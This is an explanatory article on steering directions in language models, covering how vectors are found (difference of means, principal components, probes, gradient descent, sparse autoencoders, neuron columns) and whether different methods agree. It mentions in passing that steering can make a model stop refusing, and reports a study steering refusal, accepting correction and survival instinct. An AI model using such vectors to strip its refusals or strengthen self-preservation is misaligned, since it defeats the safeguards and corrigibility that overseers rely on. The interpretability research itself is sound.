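# Steering directions in language models: naming them, adjusting them and reusing them

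## What is a steering direction, and what would make one a shared reference point?

A steering direction is a direction in the space of a language model's internal numbers. If a researcher shifts those numbers along it while the model writes, the output changes in a recognisable way. For example, the text may become more cheerful or turn to weddings, or the model may stop refusing requests. Researchers have found such directions for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and many other traits, and they usually name each one after what it appears to do.

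If "the refusal direction" meant the same thing in every laboratory, on every prompt and in every model, people could use the name as chemists use the name of a compound, to say exactly what they measured or changed. Experiments can test whether any direction should be used this way, but the question only makes sense once it is clear what the numbers in a direction are and how they are used to steer a model.

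### From text to activations

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) traces how a model processes the token "cat". A program called a tokenizer turns "cat" into a number, say 1777. The model looks that number up in a table and gets a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training. A stack of layers then reworks the vector, mixing in information from the other tokens in the text. A final step converts the result into one score, called a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities, and the model picks a token (perhaps "sleeps"), adds it to the text and repeats the process.

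Most steering changes the running vector that each token has between the lookup table and the logits. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, and that output stays unless a later layer cancels it. A vector that a researcher adds therefore reaches later layers the same way the model's own outputs do.

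An activation is the list of numbers in the stream for one token at one layer. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, has 48 layers and activations of 1,600 numbers. Activations in large models can have tens of thousands.

The individual numbers in that list need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. The rotation changes the individual numbers but preserves lengths and angles, which is one reason to look for a direction that represents cheerfulness rather than a single number that does.

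### The push, with numbers

The basic intervention fits on one line. In slightly different letters, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, write it as

h' = h + a v

Here h is the activation at one layer and one token position. The steering vector v is a list of numbers the same size as h, and the coefficient a is a single number that sets the strength of the push. A positive coefficient pushes the activation toward the trait, and a negative one pushes it away. The new activation h' replaces h, and the rest of the model runs on it with the weights unchanged. Strictly, a direction is v without regard to its length, and many researchers scale v to length 1 so that the coefficient alone sets the size of the push.

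The experimenter also has to choose where to apply the vector and how strongly. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds it at layer 40, which leaves half the network to act on it, and at every token position. The model always picks its top-scoring token, so any difference between two outputs comes from the coefficient, and a run at coefficient 0 serves as the control. Other experimenters steer only the tokens that the model generates, not the prompt; *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) supports both options. According to Hsu and colleagues, experimenters usually choose the coefficient by trial and error, generating text at a range of values, having people or another model score it, and keeping the value that scores best.

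The simplest of several ways to get v is a difference of means, which is the average activation on examples with the trait minus the average on examples without it. In a hypothetical model whose activations have only three numbers, three cheerful sentences might give (4, 5, 1), (2, 5, 3) and (3, 2, 2) at some layer, with mean (3, 4, 2). Three flat sentences might give (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 3) and (−1, −1, 1), with mean (0, 0, 2). Subtracting the means gives v = (3, 4, 0), whose length is √(9 + 16) = 5. The subtraction is meant to remove what the two sets share, which here is the third number's average of 2.

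Suppose a new token has activation h = (2, −1, 2). Researchers measure how closely h already points along v with cosine similarity. They multiply the two vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For h and v it is (6 − 4 + 0) / (3 × 5), or about 0.13.

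| Coefficient a | Activation after steering | Length | Cosine similarity with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, −1, 2) | 3.0 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | (3.5, 1, 2) | 4.2 | 0.70 |
| 2 | (8, 7, 2) | 10.8 | 0.96 |

At coefficient 2, the steering vector makes up nearly all of the activation, and little remains of what the model had computed about this token. Something similar probably explains why strong steering can spoil the text that real models produce, a common complaint that Braun also records.

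In the toy case, the coefficients also depend on the length of v. If the experimenter had first shrunk v to length 1, giving (0.6, 0.8, 0), the same two pushes would have needed coefficients of 2.5 and 10. A coefficient means little unless we know the length of v and the typical length of the model's activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), for example, used steering vectors of length 1 for every model except Gemma-3, where it left them at full size because that model's activations are so long.

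Cosine similarity can also compare two steering vectors. If a second group used its own cheerful sentences and got (4, 3, 0), the cosine with the first group's vector would be 24/25, or 0.96. In 1,600 dimensions, two vectors drawn at random typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far above what random vectors would typically produce, but two vectors with that cosine still point mostly in different directions.

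### From word arithmetic to activation addition

The idea of doing arithmetic on meanings is older than today's language models. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". This suggested that adding a gender vector to "king" would give a vector near "queen". The result became famous but did not always generalize. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one.

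Image-generation researchers were adding "smile" vectors to faces by 2016. Early steering in language models took more work. Subramani and colleagues (2022), for instance, had to run an optimisation procedure for every new vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) avoided the optimisation in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran two short prompts through the model, such as "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at a chosen layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the residual stream while the model processed a user's prompt. Without steering, GPT-2 XL continued "I hate you because" with "the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the love vector added, its continuation began "you are so beautiful".

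They also measured the effect of a wedding vector, made from the word "weddings" minus a blank. They tried it at each of the model's 48 layers, generating 200 completions of "I went up to my friend and said" per layer. At the best layer, the sixth, over 90% of the completions contained a wedding-related word, against about 2% without steering. Counting words is a crude measure, since a text can mention brides and make no sense, but a jump that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain was smaller on a harder task, making the model OPT less toxic. Steering cut its toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised its score for disfluent text from 8.9 to 13.8.

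The wedding vector worked at coefficient 1, but *Activation Addition*, the first version of the same paper by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, gives 3 to 15 as the typical range, so the problem of units was already present in the earliest version.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Why should adding a vector to a model's activations produce sensible text at all? The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent features (properties of the input, such as its topic or tone) as directions. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), splits it into two parts. One is that intensity works as scaling: to represent a feature more strongly, the model uses a longer vector in the same direction. The other is that composition works as addition: to represent several features at once, the model adds their vectors together. As a formula, in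 the notation of *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), an activation x is

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

where each v is a vector of length 1 that stands for one feature, and the a in front of it is that feature's strength. If this is how a model works, steering has a very simple reading. Adding a v raises one of the strengths in the sum and leaves the others alone.

A vector's length, or "strength", can mean two things, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). Loudness comes in degrees, so a longer vector may well represent a louder sound. For something that doesn't come in degrees, such as a particular bridge, the length is better read as how relevant the text makes it to predicting the next token.

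The hypothesis has a strong form, which covers all features, and a weak form, which covers some. The strong form has known counterexamples, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. Lee and colleagues argue that the weak form is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can say that any counterexample is a feature it doesn't cover. They propose making every claim local by naming the model, the place inside it, the feature and the dataset before asking whether the feature is linear. This is sound scientific practice, and it also shows how much a shared vocabulary would require, since a shared term has to hold beyond the setting where it was first established.

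### What a direction would have to do

Prompting a chatbot to be cheerful is easier than steering it, and Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) acknowledge in *Steer Like the LLM* that prompting often works better. Steering vectors are still attractive because each one is a fixed object. Researchers can save it in a small file, measure its length, compute its cosine with another vector and add it again later. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering vectors as "lightweight, reusable, and state-based".

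A prompt's effect is much harder to specify. Heyman and Vandeputte passed the same response through a model twice, once with a steering instruction in the prompt and once without, and subtracted the activations token by token. In Llama-3.2-3B, with an instruction to be sycophantic, the difference was large at some tokens and close to nothing at others. The difference depends on the model's weights, both prompts and all the text so far, so there is no single vector to name. They could still imitate many prompts well by using a single direction and varying its strength from token to token. Hsu and colleagues also kept the direction fixed but computed its strength from the context, which worked better than a constant strength in nearly every pairing of four models with eleven tasks. Perhaps a direction can be reused without reusing any particular setting of its strength.

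For a direction to work as a shared term, researchers would first need a repeatable way to find it. Two teams that start from different examples of the same trait should end up with vectors that point nearly the same way, or at least have the same effect. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) includes a check of this kind for vectors that change which tool a model calls, for example from an alarm clock to a route finder. The vectors steered almost as well after the experimenters rebuilt them from paraphrased requests.

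The name must also predict the effect, including on text that nobody has tried yet. The choice of words can matter a great deal. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers to read the board from the activations of a model that had learned Othello. Accuracy was between 62% and 75% with the labels "black" and "white", and reached 99% with "mine" and "yours". Even perfect accuracy would not show that the model uses this information. Testing that requires changing the activations and observing the output. A name can also be too specific for its direction. In the tool experiments, the vectors for send_email and send_message were nearly parallel, and steering from one tool to the other failed in every trial.

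The direction also needs a usable scale. Raising the coefficient should strengthen the trait predictably, and other teams should be able to interpret a setting that one team reports. Ideally, nothing else should change. Braun lists such properties as ideals and says partial success is often enough for steering. That is fair for someone who only wants to adjust one chatbot, but a common vocabulary has to meet a higher standard.

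The hardest requirement is that a direction keep the same effect when conditions change, and a change of prompt is the mildest case. In the tool experiments, steering was weaker on indirect requests such as "Should I bring a jacket to Oslo?" When the experimenters added or removed five tools, the old vectors still switched 18 to 20 of 20 sampled pairs on two smaller models, but only 11 of 20 on Llama 3.1 8B. Renaming the tools also reduced the effect, and rebuilding the vectors with the new names restored much of it.

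Switching to a different model is a bigger change. Its activations may be longer or shorter lists, and even if they are the same length, its axes need not correspond to those of the first model, so (3, 4, 0) has no meaning there until someone works out a translation. Further training changes the weights of the same model, and the old vector may or may not still work. Lee and colleagues contrast this with physics, where the universe stays the same while researchers collect evidence about it. When a new language model replaces an old one, researchers have to test again any direction they established in the old one.

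## How are steering directions found?

Researchers can find a steering direction by starting from contrasting texts, examples of the answers a model should give, a large set of unlabelled activations, or the model's own weights. To compare these methods, suppose a researcher wants a vector that makes a model write more formally, such as "Could you please send me the file?" instead of "hey, can u send that file".

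### Difference of means

If the researcher records activations for N formal and M informal texts, at one chosen layer and token position in each, the difference of means is

v = (1/N) Σ h⁺ᵢ − (1/M) Σ h⁻ⱼ

where each h⁺ comes from a formal text and each h⁻ from an informal one. The method needs no training, only averages. *Selective Steering* (2026) also scales the result to length 1.

The subtraction keeps every difference between the two averages, wanted or not. If the formal texts are also longer, or come mostly from lawyers, v will partly reflect length or legal content. Matched pairs reduce this problem. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) uses a design from Rimsky and colleagues (2024) in which both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. For formality, the question could offer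 a formal and an informal reply to the same email. The experimenter would have to vary which letter marks the formal reply, or v would also contain the difference between "A" and "B".

Token position matters because a language model processes text from left to right, so the activation at a token contains no information about the words that follow. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal", where the activation at "bar" cannot distinguish the pub from the piece of metal. Using the activation at the last token avoids this problem. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) does this with 15 examples that group things by size and 15 that group them by kind, leaving the last example in each set unfinished.

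Experimenters can't calculate the right layer in advance, so they try many. Im and Li chose layer 13 of Llama-7B-Chat, while the wedding vector worked well at the sixth layer of GPT-2 XL. The number of examples also varies. Turner and colleagues could steer with a single pair of words, while *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses 50 generated texts with the trait and 50 without. Using more examples averages out accidental differences between the texts, but not systematic ones, such as a difference in length.

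Im and Li prove that the difference of means is optimal in one precise sense. Let d be the difference h⁺ − h⁻ for a pair, and look for the single vector v that moves the informal member of each pair closest to the formal one, judged by the average squared distance. That average splits into two parts:

E‖d − v‖² = E‖d − d̄‖² + ‖d̄ − v‖²

Here E is the average over all pairs, and d̄ is the average difference. The first part does not depend on v, and the second is zero when v equals d̄, the difference of means. This holds for any collection of pairs whose averages are finite, but it concerns distances between activations, not the output text. Later layers might not process the shifted activation as formal, and a shift that is best on average can still be poor for a particular sentence.

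### Principal components and classifiers

The first principal component of a set of points is the direction along which they spread out most. In the simplest version, the researcher pools the formal and informal activations, subtracts their overall mean m, and finds the vector u of length 1 that maximises

Σ (u · (hᵢ − m))²

The labels "formal" and "informal" play no part in this. If formality is the largest difference among the texts, u will point along it.

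The sign of u is arbitrary. Replacing u with −u changes the sign of every term in the brackets but not its square, so the two vectors do equally well and the software may return either. The researcher has to check which direction is formal, for instance by seeing whether formal texts have larger products with u, and flip the vector if they do not. Otherwise, the "formality" vector could make text more casual.

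A bigger problem is that the texts may differ most in something unrelated to the trait. In the hypothetical three-number model, the first principal component of the six activations from cheerful and flat sentences is about (0.57, 0.82, 0.03), almost parallel to the difference of means, (3, 4, 0). If the third number varied ten times as widely around its average of 2 in both groups, the difference of means would not change, but the first principal component would become roughly (−0.02, 0.05, 1.00), almost perpendicular to the difference of means (cosine 0.03).

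One remedy is to subtract within pairs first. Zou and colleagues (2023) take the first principal component of the difference vectors, a method that *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) includes. Im and Li point out that this method would fail in the ideal case for steering, where every pair differs by exactly the same vector, because the differences would have no spread and the first component would be undefined.

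A linear classifier, often called a probe, uses the labels. It computes a score w · h + b for each activation h, and training adjusts w and b until formal texts score high and informal ones low. The researcher then steers with w. Im and Li show that when w starts near zero, the first training step moves it in nearly the same direction as the difference of means. Later steps can move w away from that direction, especially when there are few examples. The classifier only has to separate the two groups, and many different vectors may do that equally well.

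Im and Li compared these methods on Llama-7B-Chat, using two-option questions about seven behaviours. They always steered at the same layer, and chose each method's best multiplier between 0.5 and 3 using questions separate from the test questions. For five of the seven behaviours, the table shows the percentage of test questions on which the steered model chose the answer that shows the behaviour.

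| Behaviour | Difference of means | First component of differences | First component of activations | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90 | 64 | 66 | 80 |
| Accepting correction | 90 | 68 | 62 | 82 |
| Self-awareness | 80 | 32 | 32 | 36 |
| Survival instinct | 64 | 58 | 58 | 44 |
| Wealth seeking | 62 | 56 | 56 | 54 |

The difference of means came first on all seven behaviours, but the comparison may have been uneven. Im and Li scaled the principal components to length 1 but left the difference of means at its natural length, so a multiplier of at most 3 may have given the principal components too small a push. The two principal-component methods also gave the wanted answers average probabilities within half a percentage point of each other on every behaviour, as one would expect if neither vector was having much effect.

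Im and Li also plotted the activations for accepting correction. The two groups separated clearly along the difference of means and the classifier's vector, but not along the principal components. So a principal component is a reasonable choice for formality only if the texts differ in little else.

### Vectors trained by gradient descent

Unlike these methods, gradient descent chooses the vector v by its effect on the model's output. The researcher supplies prompts with the responses the model ought to give, such as emails with formal replies. Training changes only the numbers in v and leaves the model's weights fixed. At each step, the computer calculates how a small change to each number would affect the probability of the formal replies, then adjusts v to make those replies more likely.

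*Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) recounts that the earliest goal was to make a model produce one exact sequence of words, which is narrower than a trait. A vector counted as a "steering vector" only if adding it had this effect when the model always picked its top-scoring token. The experimenters trained such vectors in the smallest GPT-2 for 256 sequences from films, books, news and Wikipedia. They also trained vectors for positive and negative Yelp reviews, then subtracted one group's average from the other's to get a vector for sentiment. The two methods can therefore be combined, using gradient descent to produce the vectors and a difference of means to extract what they share.

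Current methods usually train one vector on many responses at once. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, use 72 pairs for each concept, where a pair is an ordinary response and a steered response to the same instruction. GPT-4o-mini writes the steered ones. The simplest objective is to minimise

L(v) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, with a v added)

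where x is the email and yᵢ is the i-th token of the formal reply. The loss falls as the model gives each next token of that reply a higher probability.

Nothing in this formula prevents v from doing other things as well. It might make the model ignore questions, or repeat polite phrases. Some researchers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the unsteered model:

L(v) + λ KL(steered ‖ unsteered)

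KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The number λ sets the penalty's weight. If the unsteered model gives two next words a probability of 50% each and steering makes that 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.02. At 90% and 10% it is 0.37, so the objective penalizes large changes far more than small ones. Hewitt trains his vectors with an objective of this general kind in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

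Another way to keep the unsteered model in view is to train on preferences. BiPO, from Cao and colleagues (2024), uses both the formal reply y⁺ and the ordinary reply y. It computes

Δ = log [p_v(y⁺) / p(y⁺)] − log [p_v(y) / p(y)]

where p_v is a probability under steering and p one without it. Training with a positive coefficient raises Δ, so the formal reply gains more than the ordinary one does. With a negative coefficient the preference reverses, and subtracting the same vector should make the reply less formal.

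Wu and colleagues think that comparing with the unsteered model is a mistake when the wanted behaviour is unusual. An unsteered model would almost never mention the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to a programming question, so an objective that holds the steered model near it works against the goal. Their own method, RePS, leaves the comparison out of the preference score:

Δ⁺ = (β / |y⁺|) log p_v(y⁺) − (1 / |y|) log p_v(y)

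The bars stand for the number of tokens, and dividing by it keeps long replies from dominating. The weight β is at least 1, and it grows when the unsteered model assigns the steered reply a much lower probability than the ordinary one. In the same training run, RePS also trains the vector to suppress the trait. It replaces h with h − (max(0, h · v) / ‖v‖²) v, which removes any part of the activation in the direction of v, and trains the model to prefer the ordinary reply when this change is applied.

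Across four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS steered better than BiPO and the simple objective but worse than prompting. Wu and colleagues draw the coefficient at random from a fixed list at each training step, so a single vector has to work at several strengths, which helps anyone who hopes to reuse it.

Training can need very little data. Researchers have trained vectors on a single example, and these vectors changed whether models refused many other inputs. To reproduce such a vector, a second team would need the training examples, the objective, the penalty's weight, the starting point and the number of steps, because different settings may lead to different solutions in a network with many layers.

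### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, does not start from formality or any other trait. It is a small separate network trained on a large number of a model's activations, with no labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a long list. Jørgensen and Hansen give its two halves as

z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It takes an activation x and produces z, which has one number for each entry, or feature, in the list. The function σ sets to zero every number below a learned threshold and leaves the rest as they are. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each feature's number by that feature's own vector, a row of W_dec, and adds up the results. Both lines also include a fixed offset, b. Training minimises

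‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where ‖z‖₀ counts the features that are not zero. The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second rewards using few features.

In the three-number model, the activation (3, 4, 2) could be written as 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1), with every other feature at zero. This copy is exact, and the second term adds 2λ to the training loss. Real SAEs have far more features than the activation has numbers, so many different topics and styles can each have their own feature.

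Each SAE feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. Jørgensen and Hansen argue for steering with the decoder vector because the encoder detects the feature, while the decoder generates it. To detect a feature well, the encoder may have to correct for other properties of the text. If formal texts tend to be long, for instance, an encoder could detect formality better by subtracting some of the signal for length. Adding its vector to an activation would then also push toward shorter text. The decoder vector is what the SAE adds when it reconstructs an activation that contains the feature.

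Once a feature has been chosen, a researcher can add its decoder vector like any other steering vector. Jørgensen and Hansen instead clamp the feature, which means fixing its number at a value α on every token. They set aside the copying error x − x̂, change the feature's number from z_f to α, decode, and put the error back. Written out, the new activation is

x + (α − z_f) d_f

where d_f is the feature's decoder vector. Clamping is thus ordinary steering with a coefficient that changes from token to token: a token that already has plenty of the feature gets a smaller push.

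The SAE returns thousands of vectors and does not identify the one for formality, so the researcher still needs formal and informal texts to choose among them. One score that *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes, from Zhao and colleagues (2025), divides the gap between a feature's two averages by the sum of its variances in the two sets:

sᵢ = |mean on formal − mean on informal| / (variance on formal + variance on informal)

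A feature that averages 6 on formal texts and 1 on informal ones, with a variance of 1 in each, scores 2.5. A feature that averages 10 and 2 has a larger gap but scores only 0.5, because its variances of 10 and 6 make the gap less reliable.

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) finds the features that are active across a batch of example texts, steers with each feature's decoder vector, and keeps the vector that performs best.

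Researchers can also use many features together. They average each feature's activations on the two sets, subtract, keep the largest positive and negative differences, and set the rest to zero. The decoder then turns the result into a single vector. If they kept every feature, this vector would be the difference of means again, except for what the SAE fails to reconstruct. Selecting features is meant to remove the accidental differences that plain averaging keeps. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tests selections of 100 to 1,500 features on Gemma2-2B.

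How well SAE vectors steer seems to depend heavily on this choice. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that even simple baselines beat them, but Jørgensen and Hansen got much better results by using labelled data to choose the features. Training SAEs also takes a lot of compute, so most people use published ones. *Where Steering Signals Come From* used public SAEs for Gemma and Llama, but found no suitable one for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and left that model out of its SAE experiments.

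### Neuron output vectors

A model's weights also contain many ready-made vectors. Each layer of a language model includes a block of neurons called the MLP. For each token, a neuron computes a number, its activation, then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. The fixed vector is a column of a weight matrix called the down projection. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. A researcher can copy the column and add it to the residual stream directly, whatever the context.

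Many researchers had given up on single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap argue that neurons look less mixed if one considers what they add as well as what activates them. Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), gives the example of neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so the choice of layer may matter less for these vectors than for others.

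*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published the same month by the company Goodfire, also concludes that neurons are sparse and predictable and that short descriptions fit them. But one of its examples suggests some caution, because a neuron that responds to Colorado also responds, in rare cases, to tornadoes.

To find a formality vector this way in Llama-3.1-8B, a researcher has to search almost 460,000 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers). Shone and Dunlap use three kinds of information about each neuron: the passages that activate it most, an automatically written description, and a readout from the Jacobian lens, a method that links a vector to the words it makes a model more likely to produce. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search then picks the neurons that fit the trait. For formality, the input would be a short description of the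 trait, and the output would be the columns of one or more neurons. No one has to write contrasting emails, but other models had to write the neuron descriptions first.

Researchers need to check the sign here too. The "John" neuron promotes "John" only when its activation is negative, so a researcher who wants the model to output "John" more often has to subtract the neuron's column. The neuron's automated description, which covers only when it activates, does not mention "John".

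Shone and Dunlap report that neuron vectors steer open-weight models about as well as trained methods do, even though no one optimised them for steering. Neurons did less well as detectors, recognising harmful text better than keyword or similarity search in most cases but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. A neuron vector is also easier to refer to, because "Layer 28, neuron 2760" identifies exactly one vector for anyone with the same copy of the model, whereas rebuilding a difference of means requires the original texts.

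### Are trained vectors less natural?

Hewitt writes that vectors found by gradient descent steer better than differences of means, while keeping the quality of the text and causing fewer side effects on other behaviour. He cites Cao and colleagues, Wu, Yu and colleagues, and his own 2026 comparison, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*, whose tasks include making responses more positive. This does not contradict Im and Li, because the trained vectors in their comparison came from a classifier that was trained to tell two sets of activations apart, not from training on the model's output.

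Some researchers accept that trained vectors work well but doubt that they reveal much about the model. A difference of means comes from activations that the model produced while processing ordinary text. Gradient descent can search the whole space for any vector that makes the wanted words more likely, and it may find one that the model would never produce by itself.

Trained steering vectors can behave strangely. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model for four different tasks, one at each of four lengths. Someone who believes that concepts are directions could argue that this vector is an artefact of the training and not one of the model's concepts.

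Hewitt rejects that reply. He argues that an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and he sees no reason to call it, or an SAE's vector, more natural than a trained vector. He says anyone who thinks the difference matters should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes his examples, though he allows that such a definition may exist.

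If gradient descent can fit four unrelated tasks into one direction, then a trained vector's success at making text formal is weak evidence that the model itself represents formality along that direction. Someone who only wants formal emails can ignore this, but it matters to anyone who wants to call the vector "the formality direction" and expects that name to stay accurate on new text or at a new strength.

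Neuron output vectors may be the most natural steering directions, since the model regularly adds them to its own activations. But a neuron adds its vector only in certain contexts and within a certain range of strengths. A researcher who adds the same vector at every token, perhaps several times more strongly than the neuron ever does, may create activations that the model has never produced. So the kind of definition Hewitt asks for would probably have to cover strength and context as well as the vector.

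## Do different methods find the same direction?

Suppose one researcher makes a formality vector by taking a difference of means, and another trains one by gradient descent. Both vectors make emails more formal. If they also point in nearly the same direction, the researchers can use the same name for both with little trouble. But in published comparisons between methods, cosine similarities range from almost 1 to well below 0.

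### How closely the vectors agree

Methods sometimes agree very closely because their formulas are mathematically equivalent. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image models, compared three extraction methods and found cosines above 0.99 between their vectors in every experiment. The three formulas are equivalent when the two sets of examples are the same size. FastCAV, for example, subtracts the mean of all the examples and then averages those that have the trait, which gives exactly half the difference of means.

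Changing the wording of the examples can change the direction much more. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-chat, using seven prompt formats for each. Some formats included the answer, some began with an instruction, and some contained five worked examples. Vectors from the same questions in different formats had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. On average they steered about equally well, although steering made the wanted answer less likely for roughly a third of the test samples. Within a single format, vectors from different samples of 200 to 500 examples had cosines above 0.99, but vectors from only 5 to 30 examples varied widely.

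The method can also determine whether different traits appear to share one direction. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) covers six traits related to how a model monitors its own situation. The differences of means for all six lay nearly along a single line, apparently because each contained the same large signal that someone had modified the prompt. Classifiers trained on the same traits in Qwen3-235B gave vectors almost at right angles to one another, with an average cosine of 0.05.

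In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) compared four methods of finding a steering vector on one task. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and counted how often the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Two methods took a difference of means, one from the model's own responses and one from template text. The other two used gradient descent. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, all four vectors made Gemma-3 12B mention the hint more often, by 24 to 28 percentage points.

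Nguyen and colleagues compared the four methods' vectors on GPQA, a set of harder science questions. The two differences of means had a cosine of 0.80 with each other and the two trained vectors had a cosine of 0.43, but every cosine between a difference of means and a trained vector was within 0.04 of zero. They conclude that similar behaviour does not require a shared direction. However, the difference of means from the model's own responses raised the rate on GPQA by only 6 ± 9 points, so these vectors may point in different directions and hardly work. Their comparison between datasets is more persuasive. A vector from BBH, a set of reasoning problems, also worked on MMLU, although its cosine with the MMLU vector was only 0.04. But the two vectors came from different layers, which makes the cosine harder to interpret.

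### Why different vectors could have the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) offer a general explanation in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. If the later layers do not respond to some component of a vector, adding any amount of that component does not change the output. Many different vectors then have the same effect, and no experiment on the output can distinguish between them. Statisticians call such a quantity "non-identifiable".

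The derivation starts with a small push. Let o(h) be the list of logits that the model produces from an activation h. For a steering vector v and a small coefficient a,

o(h + a v) ≈ o(h) + a J v

J, the Jacobian, is a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the activation. Each entry gives the rate at which one logit changes as one of those numbers changes. Now suppose there is a vector n for which J n = 0. Then

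J(v + βn) = J v + β J n = J v

for every number β, so v and v + βn change the logits by the same amount. All the vectors n with this property make up the null space of J. If an activation has d numbers and J responds to r independent directions, the null space has d − r dimensions.

Two vectors can point in largely opposite directions and still steer identically. If activations have three numbers, the vocabulary has two tokens, and the rows of J are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), then the third number has no effect on the logits. The cheerfulness vector (3, 4, 0) from the earlier example changes the two logits by 3 and 4. So do (3, 4, 12) and (3, 4, −12), although each has a cosine of only 25/65, or 0.38, with the cheerfulness vector, and their cosine with each other is −0.70.

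Venkatesh and Kurapath looked for this in real models by steering the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They studied formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, and computed each v as a difference of means over 50 pairs of prompts. In one formality pair, the first prompt asked for a professional email about quarterly results and the second for a text to a friend on the same subject. Automatic classifiers then scored the generated text for the trait.

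In one experiment they added random vectors of length 1, each at right angles to v, and compared the scores with those from v alone. They measured the gap with Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores) and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

In another experiment they compared v with the first principal component of the same activations. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but the absolute value of d never exceeded about 0.25. The most extreme case was sentiment in Llama, where the cosine was −0.54 and d was 0.19.

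### Testing the argument

The algebra is correct, but the experiments are weaker evidence than they look. The random vectors had length 1, while v kept its natural length, which the paper does not give. If v were 10 units long, adding a unit vector at right angles to it would give a vector with cosine similarity 0.995 to v. Almost any model would respond to both vectors in the same way, with or without a null space. Raising the coefficient does not help, because it scales v and the added vector equally.

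An appendix contains a fairer test, in which the added vector is as long as v. Steering Qwen toward formality moved its logits a distance of 43.7, and adding the vector moved them another 40.9. This second distance would be close to zero if the later layers did not respond to the addition. Across the five traits, the addition moved Qwen's logits 85% to 105% as far as steering did. For Llama, the range was 54% to 84%.

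Venkatesh and Kurapath draw a different conclusion from the same data. They point out that adding the orthogonal vector changed the logits less than replacing v with a random vector of equal length. In Qwen, the change was about 0.71 times as large. Geometry alone would predict this ratio, because replacing v with a random vector moves the activation about √2 times as far as adding an orthogonal one, and 1/√2 is about 0.71. Llama's ratios were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, probably because v had a stronger effect there than a random vector and the replacement also removes v.

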